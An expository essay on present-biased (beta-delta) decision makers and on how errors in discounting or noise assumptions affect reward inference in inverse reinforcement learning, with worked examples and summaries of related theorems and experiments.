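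Participants took on about 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, but predicted a drop of only 10 percent. The estimated β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the specification, while the β that participants expected of themselves was between 0.80 and 0.88. Most participants therefore knew the direction of their bias but underestimated its size.

That is a problem for any model that assumes full sophistication, because even a small misjudgement can change the prediction completely. For example, the person with the report, who has a β of 0.59 and a last film worth 13, might believe their later selves will have a β of 0.66.

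- On Saturday 1 they expect to write the report next week, and wait, since 0.59 × 5 is 2.95 and the first film is worth 3.
- On Saturday 2 they expect to write it on Saturday 3, and wait again, since 0.59 × 8 is 4.72 and that day's film is worth 5.
- On Saturday 3 they compare 8 with 7.67 and wait once more.

They write on Saturday 4 and miss the best film. A fully sophisticated person with the same β would have written on Saturday 2. An analyst who knew β was 0.59 but assumed full sophistication would conclude from the date that the last film was worth less than 5.08.

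Estimates also differ between effort and money. For money, Cerrone and colleagues found a β between 0.95 and 1.09, which they could not distinguish from 1. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested 494 people in Kenya and found a β between 0.90 and 0.92, but only when a same-day payment reached the participant's phone straight after the session. Cheung (2020) reported strong present bias for both food and money. When the earlier date was the day of the decision, participants asked for 4.2 percent more food and 7 percent more money on that day. Answers about money may also reflect when people expect to spend it.

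Some people do unpleasant work early instead of putting it off. Freeman and Laughren gave people a task they could complete on one of several days, with no way to commit themselves in advance. Of 82 participants, 50 were time-consistent in every test, and 29 of those 50 always did the task on the first day it was available, even when that meant more work. The β-δ model would need a β above 1 to fit these 29 participants' choices.

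Another objection to comparing choices made in advance with choices made on the day is that people learn things in between, for example that they have slept badly. Cerrone and colleagues cite Strack and Taubinsky, who show that if the analyst sees only which option people prefer, several accounts of what they learned can explain the same reversal. Amounts, such as the wage at which someone would change their mind, are more informative than rankings.

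The experiments suggest that β for effort is often around 0.75. In the film example, a β that high leaves only one range for x, so the two-range problem would not arise for a typical participant. But these estimates are group averages, and a value learner that serves one person can't assume they are typical.

### One more question about the films

A well-chosen question can sometimes show what matters even when β is not known accurately. Suppose the person wrote the report on Saturday 1 and β is between 0.4 and 0.6. The last film's value x is then either between 3/β and 5/β or at least 8/β. The analyst offers the person a single choice between bearing an immediate cost of 6.5 and missing the last film next week. No other self makes a decision between that choice and the film.

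The person acts now if βx is at least 6.5, which means x is at least 6.5/β. This threshold is between the two ranges whatever β is, because 6.5 is between 5 and 8. So someone in the lower range always waits, and someone in the upper range always acts. The person doesn't have to predict any later choice, so a naive person gives the same answer as a sophisticated one.

The question also distinguishes the two ranges when choices are noisy. Each range of βx is at least 1.5 units from the threshold. With β = 0.59 and s = 0.5, a person with x = 6.8 acts now less than 1 percent of the time, and a person with x = 18 does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. For the original report, the corresponding probabilities of choosing Saturday 1 were 0.85 and 0.89, which hardly distinguish the two.

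Changing the available dates can also help distinguish the two ranges. A person who doesn't receive the assignment until Saturday 3 writes it that day if 8 is at most βx, which is true throughout the upper range and false throughout the lower one. However, the upper range starts exactly at that threshold, so noise would make people near it hard to classify.

In the tariff example, a second deadline also helps. Someone with β = 0.8 who switches on day 2 when the deadline is day 20 could have a daily saving v in any of four ranges. If the deadline were day 21, they would switch on day 1 if v is between 1.25 and 2.5, and on day 3 if it is anywhere else in the four ranges. Both tests require the person to face the problem again with the same tastes, and the analyst to know the immediate costs, which were unknown in the parking fine example.

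The question about the film doesn't determine β. The analyst could vary the immediate cost until the person is indifferent, but that cost equals βx. If it is 9, x could be 18 with β = 0.5, or 16 with β = 0.5625.

To separate them, the analyst could also ask the person, well before either date, to choose between missing the last film and missing an earlier film of known value. Both losses are in the future, so β applies to both and cancels. With δ = 1, the person is indifferent when the earlier film is worth x. If that happens at 18, β must be 9/18, or 0.5. The early choice has to be binding, though. If a later self could reverse it, a sophisticated person would have to take that self's behaviour into account, and the choice would again depend on the game between selves.

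### Commitment as evidence

Offering someone a binding commitment can be informative even if they can only accept or refuse it. A time-consistent person has no reason to pay for fewer options, but a sophisticated present-biased person may. In the gym example, two people behaved identically at the gym but responded differently to the offer of a membership that would force them to exercise.

However, a single offer of commitment is not enough to measure β. Accepting it shows that the person prefers being bound on those terms to staying free, and many combinations of β, δ and utilities could produce that preference. Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that a typical field experiment offers commitment once, in one period. They show that β and δ can be separated if people can also choose today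 to be bound from a later date while staying free in the next period. β applies equally to everything that this delayed commitment changes, so the decision mainly reflects δ, while the decision to be bound immediately also depends on β.

Demand for commitment doesn't always follow the theory. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi offered households a contract that bundled a bed net with two later insecticide treatments, so buyers couldn't put off paying for the treatments. Sophisticated households should have liked it most, but by their estimates, naive households bought it more often. Cerrone and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carrera and others in which making people more aware of their present bias reduced their demand for commitment. A value learner that treated every such purchase as a sign of sophistication would often be wrong.

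Refusing commitment is even harder to interpret. Heidhues and Strack prove that in their task model, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, even if they are fully sophisticated. When how burdensome the task is each day is drawn independently from the same distribution, an extra day gives the person another chance of a convenient one. Today's self gains from that chance despite expecting later selves to delay too much.

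Some students do set themselves early deadlines. In the 2019 version of their paper, Heidhues and Strack conclude that these students either don't have β-δ preferences or expect their circumstances to change, for instance because they will be busier later in the term. Counting self-imposed deadlines would therefore miss people who are well aware of their present bias but expect their circumstances to stay much the same.

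## How sensitive are the models that value learners use?

Economists often want to know β for its own sake, while machine learning researchers mostly want the utilities, which they call the *reward function*. They call inferring it from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner observes a *policy*, the probability of each action in each state, and looks for rewards that would produce it. Most of this work assumes exponential discounting, so it is of little use for studying people who change their minds.

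### The first learner to consider sophistication

About ten years ago, Evans and colleagues introduced naive and sophisticated agents to value learning. Their agents look for a meal on a small grid of streets. They weight an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of discounting. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at the door even if it is the worse meal overall.

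The learner's priors for all the unknowns are independent and uniform over bounded ranges. The unknowns include which restaurants the agent believes are open.

In one scenario Alice sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. An identical doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have had no reason to walk this far. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she passed the shop.

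Beth is the sophisticated person who makes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop. If the learner allows for false beliefs, her walk could also mean that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

Human judges mostly explained these walks as the model did. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the agent walk to the café twice, then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. The people and the model agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency, which explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

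In the last experiment, 50 people judged the person who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Fifty-four percent thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the human result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Human judges could also share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues said that finding a different standard of comparison was a priority for later work.

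The paper infers the discount parameter k along with everything else and doesn't compare results at neighbouring fixed values. But in this kind of model, a small change in k can change what the agent does. With these weights, the later self in the gym example exercises if 30/(1 + k) is at least 16, which means k is at most 0.875. Without noise, a sophisticated agent buys the membership and exercises at k = 0.87 but stays at home at k = 0.88.

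The noise in their model smooths this switch, so with s = 1 the probability of buying falls only from 0.56 to 0.54. But even a learner with an exact model of how a person discounts might be unable to infer what the person values.

### Perfect data and the wrong advice

Skalse and Abate study this problem in their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting. They assume that the learner knows the discount function, the noise and the environment, and has observed enough behaviour to know the agent's whole policy. Their sophisticated agent makes noisy choices but expects its later selves to choose without noise.

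Let Q(state, action) be the value of an action to the current self, given what the later selves will do. Theorem 6 of the paper establishes that two reward functions produce the same sophisticated policy exactly when

Q₂(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) − Φ(state)

for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between options. Subtracting the same number from every option in a state changes none of them. Skalse and Abate also prove that every possible Φ has a reward function to go with it, so the learner always has infinitely many to choose from.

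The gym example illustrates this with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The "original" column below has the usual rewards. For the "alternative" column, I subtract 30 from the rewards for both options at the gym and add 15 to the reward for buying the membership.

| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Leaving the gym without exercising | 0 | −30 |
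| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Going straight home | 0 | 0 |

At the gym, exercising is worse than leaving by 1 unit in both columns. At the start, the sophisticated agent expects to leave the gym, so it values buying at −1 in the original column and at 14 − ½ × 30 = −1 in the alternative one. Every choice probability is the same in both columns, so further observation in this environment could not distinguish them.

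Suppose an assistant tries to help this person act on their long-run preferences by removing the present bias from its calculations. With the original rewards, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the assistant should encourage it. With the alternative rewards, it is worth 14 − 46 + 30 = −2, so the person should stay at home. The alternative rewards describe somebody who enjoys signing up but hates being in a gym. Such a person may be unlikely, but the learner has to get this from its prior, since the behaviour provides no evidence either way.

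Theorems 8 and 9 generalise the example. Let d₁ be the discount function of the observed person and d₂ the one that somebody wants to use with the inferred rewards. For any reward function R₁, there is another one, R₂, such that

policy(R₁, d₁) = policy(R₂, d₁), but policy(R₁, d₂) ≠ policy(R₂, d₂).

By Theorem 9, this holds in almost every environment if d₁ and d₂ give different weights to a reward one step away. The environment only needs a non-final state whose probability depends on the agent's action. In the β-δ model this weight is βδ, so the theorem covers any two people with different values of βδ.

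Two discount functions can also give the next step the same weight but later steps different weights. Agents with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and β = 0.625, δ = 0.8 behaved identically in the gym example but valued a forced membership differently. Theorem 8 covers such pairs, but it guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment. Both theorems also apply to naive agents. In the gym example, a naive agent with β = 1/2 values buying at 6 in either column, and then leaves without exercising.

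A learner can resolve the ambiguity by fixing some utilities in advance, as Abbring and colleagues did when they set the utility of one option to zero. If leaving the gym is worth 0, only the original column remains possible. But such an assumption can be wrong. Suppose the person feels guilty about leaving, which gives leaving a utility of −4, and their true utilities are −1 for buying, −20 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. A learner that sets the guilt to zero would infer −3 for buying and −16 for exercising. It would then put the long-run value of the membership at 11 instead of 9. This error is tolerable and grows in proportion to the guilt the learner ignores.

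### A small error in an ordinary discount rate

People without any present bias leave a similar ambiguity behind. In their case it has a simple form, *potential shaping*, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to describe which reward functions a learner can't tell apart:

new reward = old reward + δ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Potential shaping adds an amount to the agent's reward when it enters a state and subtracts that amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. For an agent that discounts by δ, the two changes cancel, so its behaviour stays the same. A model is *invariant to potential shaping* if such changes never alter the policy it predicts. The standard models with exponential discounting all have this property, with or without noise.

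The loan cancels only at the δ it was designed for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) generalizes this point. Its Theorem 4 shows that if the learner may consider every possible reward function, no model that is invariant to potential shaping can tolerate any error in the discount rate, however small.

To see how, suppose a person can take a one-year course or skip it. They enjoy the course by 1 unit at the start and get nothing from it afterwards, and their true δ is 0.95. The learner assumes 0.96. From the person's choices it can tell that the course is worth 1 unit more than skipping it, and two of the many reward functions that fit are these:

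| | Start of the course | End of the course | Value at δ = 0.96 | Value at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards with a loan | −191 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

If the learner settles on the rewards with the loan and somebody later uses them with the correct discount rate, the advice will be to skip the course. Checking the learner's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the learner predicts this person's choices perfectly with its own value of 0.96.

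A more accurate discount rate doesn't rule out the mistake. If the learner assumed 0.951, rewards of −1,901 and 2,000 would cause the same mistake. But the offsetting amounts have to grow as the error shrinks, because the change in the value of the course is the error in δ times the size of the loan. This matters a good deal for how seriously to take the theorem. If the learner could be sure that no single reward was larger than 20 units, an error of 0.01 could change the comparison by at most 0.2.

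Large offsetting amounts are sometimes plausible. People endure a lot now for large gains later when they train for a profession or have an operation. A learner that rules out such rewards to avoid the theorem's conclusion would infer those people's values incorrectly.

The same arithmetic is more worrying with present bias. In the gym example, the assistant knows β exactly and deliberately replaces 1/2 with 1. The gap between the two discount functions is therefore 0.5 rather than 0.01, and an offset of 20 units changes the long-run value of exercising by 10. With β = 0.95, by contrast, an offset would have to exceed 260 units to turn the original value of 13 negative. The ambiguity therefore matters most when present bias is strong, which is also when an assistant would most want to correct it.

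Errors in the noise scale are much less harmful. In the standard softmax model, a learner that assumes twice the true s infers rewards twice as large, which leaves their order unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about experts whose noise the learner misjudges. This holds only if all the rewards can be rescaled together. In the film problem, the analyst already knew what the first three films were worth, so only x could change, and the assumed noise affected the estimate.

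### Smooth prediction is not enough

Removing the jumps in prediction described in earlier sections does not make a model safe for inference. In Theorem 3 of their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model guarantees accurate rewards when the observed policy is slightly wrong, however small the error.

With s = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.02 units chooses tea 50.5 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5 percent of the time. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Reducing the standard error of that frequency to half a percentage point would take about 10,000 choices.

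Continuity causes the trouble. If similar rewards always lead to similar policies, then two similar rewards on either side of indifference must lead to almost the same policy, even though they rank the options in opposite orders. The learner infers rewards from the policy, so a small error can become a large error in the inferred rewards.

This example isn't very alarming, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, since one could exclude reward functions that are close to zero everywhere. But the theorem still holds if every reward function must have the same overall size, because adding a loan can make a reward function large enough. In the course example with δ = 0.96, rewards of −191.98 and 200 favour the course by 0.02, and rewards of −192.02 and 200 favour skipping it by 0.02. Both pairs are large, and they produce nearly the same behaviour.

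Discontinuous predictions and unstable inference can therefore occur separately. In the film problem at β = 0.59 without noise, the predictions jump, but an analyst who sees a report on Saturday 2 can be certain that x is between 8.47 and 13.56, because the jumps occur at both ends of that range. In the tea example, the predictions are smooth but the inference is unstable.

The ambiguity in the gym example also differs from equilibrium switching. The agent stays at home and its later self would leave the gym under both sets of rewards, so no equilibrium changes. Knowing β exactly wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, but knowing how the person feels about leaving the gym would. In the film example, the analyst knows every utility except x, so there is no room for a loan, but a report on Saturday 1 still leaves two separate ranges for x. The exact value of β matters here, because changing it from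 0.59 to 0.61 joins the two ranges into one.

A value learner for sophisticated people can face both problems at once, because it may be unclear which plan the person is following, and many reward functions may fit each plan.

### How far the negative theorems reach

Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case. A model fails if there is even one pair of reward functions that the learner might confuse, even if the learner would almost never encounter that pair. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of reward functions, or using a probability distribution over them, could give more favourable results. But it is difficult to exclude the functions that cause failures without also excluding the true one.

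Their measure of distance between reward functions is also demanding. It compares how two functions rank all possible policies and ignores how strong the preferences are. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 is typical of unrelated functions. Theorem 4 rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. By this measure, mistaking the tea drinker for a coffee drinker is the worst possible error, though the person would lose only 0.02 units per drink. The measure makes more sense for a system that will optimise hard for whatever it has inferred, because it limits how much such a system could lose relative to the best and worst available outcomes.

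The 2024 theorem on discount rates is also about exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate left open whether the same holds for hyperbolic discounting, and in 2025 they again left errors in a non-exponential discount function to future work. The gym example suggests that the result would hold for hyperbolic discounting too, though one environment doesn't prove it. If the learner assumed β = 0.51 and the truth were 0.50, a loan that cancels at 0.51 would leave a remainder of 0.01 times its size.

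Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also prove that for any data set with continuous actions, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong. This person's behaviour differs from the learner's model only at the exact actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to behave that way.

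Their positive theorem requires two conditions. The data must single out one reward function, and the log-likelihood must have a single peak with a curvature of at least c everywhere. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the true and the assumed choice probabilities.

So if a learner's model of people improves, the upper bound on the learner's error falls in proportion. Hong and colleagues also show that, for a person who discounts exponentially, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate.

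That last limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.96, I get a maximum divergence of 50. A model could stay within that limit while assigning a probability of about 2 in 10²² to something the person always does. The simulations are more encouraging than the formula. They placed a short-sighted agent in three small grids with a distant goal, a smaller reward nearby, and lava, and the learner assumed the agent was more patient than it was. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually with the error in the model.

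The pattern was similar with human data. Ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The inferred location became more accurate as the learner's model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards how they really played.

In all these tests, though, the learner had only one unknown number to find, so the tests could not cover a loan, which needs at least two rewards that can move in opposite directions. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues never establish how often the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues treat the ambiguity of rewards as a separate subject. They describe a simple navigation problem that violates the curvature condition, and warn that a learner relying on the theorem there could be catastrophically wrong without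 knowing it.

A sophisticated person with a report to write is another such case. Hong and colleagues explain that, under their condition, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become more attractive again. Writing on Saturday 1 becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as the value of the last film rises, which is why the likelihood of x had two peaks at s = 0.5. Enough noise to remove the second peak also makes c so small that the limit on the error is useless.

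### Recent tests with misjudged planning

Simulations and human experiments can show whether the worst cases occur in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved. Hong and colleagues also conclude that better models reduce these errors, but the two studies differ on how much a wrong model should worry us.

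A wrong discount rate can even be useful if the learner's purpose is to imitate an expert. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) show that when data are scarce, a learner often imitates an expert better if it assumes the expert is less patient than they are. A patient agent could follow many more policies than an impatient one, so a learner that considers all of them can fit chance patterns in a small data set. Assuming too little patience also makes the imitation worse, so an intermediate discount rate works best. They recommend choosing the rate that best predicts held-out behaviour, a method that worked in four test tasks.

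Xu and colleagues judge success by how well the resulting policy performs under the true rewards, and don't check whether the inferred rewards are correct. A discount rate chosen this way may therefore be deliberately wrong. Someone who took it as a measurement of the person's patience, or combined the inferred rewards with a different rate, would have the problem from the course example.

The most recent human evidence concerns how far ahead people look. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual assumption of unlimited foresight with a limited planning depth that varies from moment to moment. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. With this change, the learner correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the first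 task, up from 55 percent, and 72 percent in the second, up from 63 percent.

The new method inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard one, even though it assumed a substantially different planning process and made better predictions. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so both methods could share an error. The driving task also involved planning only about two to five seconds ahead. Sophistication makes a difference when people expect a later self to undo their plans, and people in these tasks had little reason to worry about that.

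Other researchers try to avoid assuming a model of behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between behaviour and rewards from examples, and could in principle pick up present bias without anyone specifying β. But it needs examples in which the rewards are already known, and for real people the rewards are what has to be inferred. Learning both the rewards and the connection from one person's behaviour doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate what someone wants from how they decide.

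*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose poorly at first and improve with practice. It proves that a value learner can recover the agents' preferences in some versions of this problem and that no guarantee is possible in others. Unlike these agents' mistakes, a sophisticated person's present bias need not fade over time. None of these recent studies measures how much the inferred utilities change when a value learner uses a slightly wrong β for a sophisticated person.
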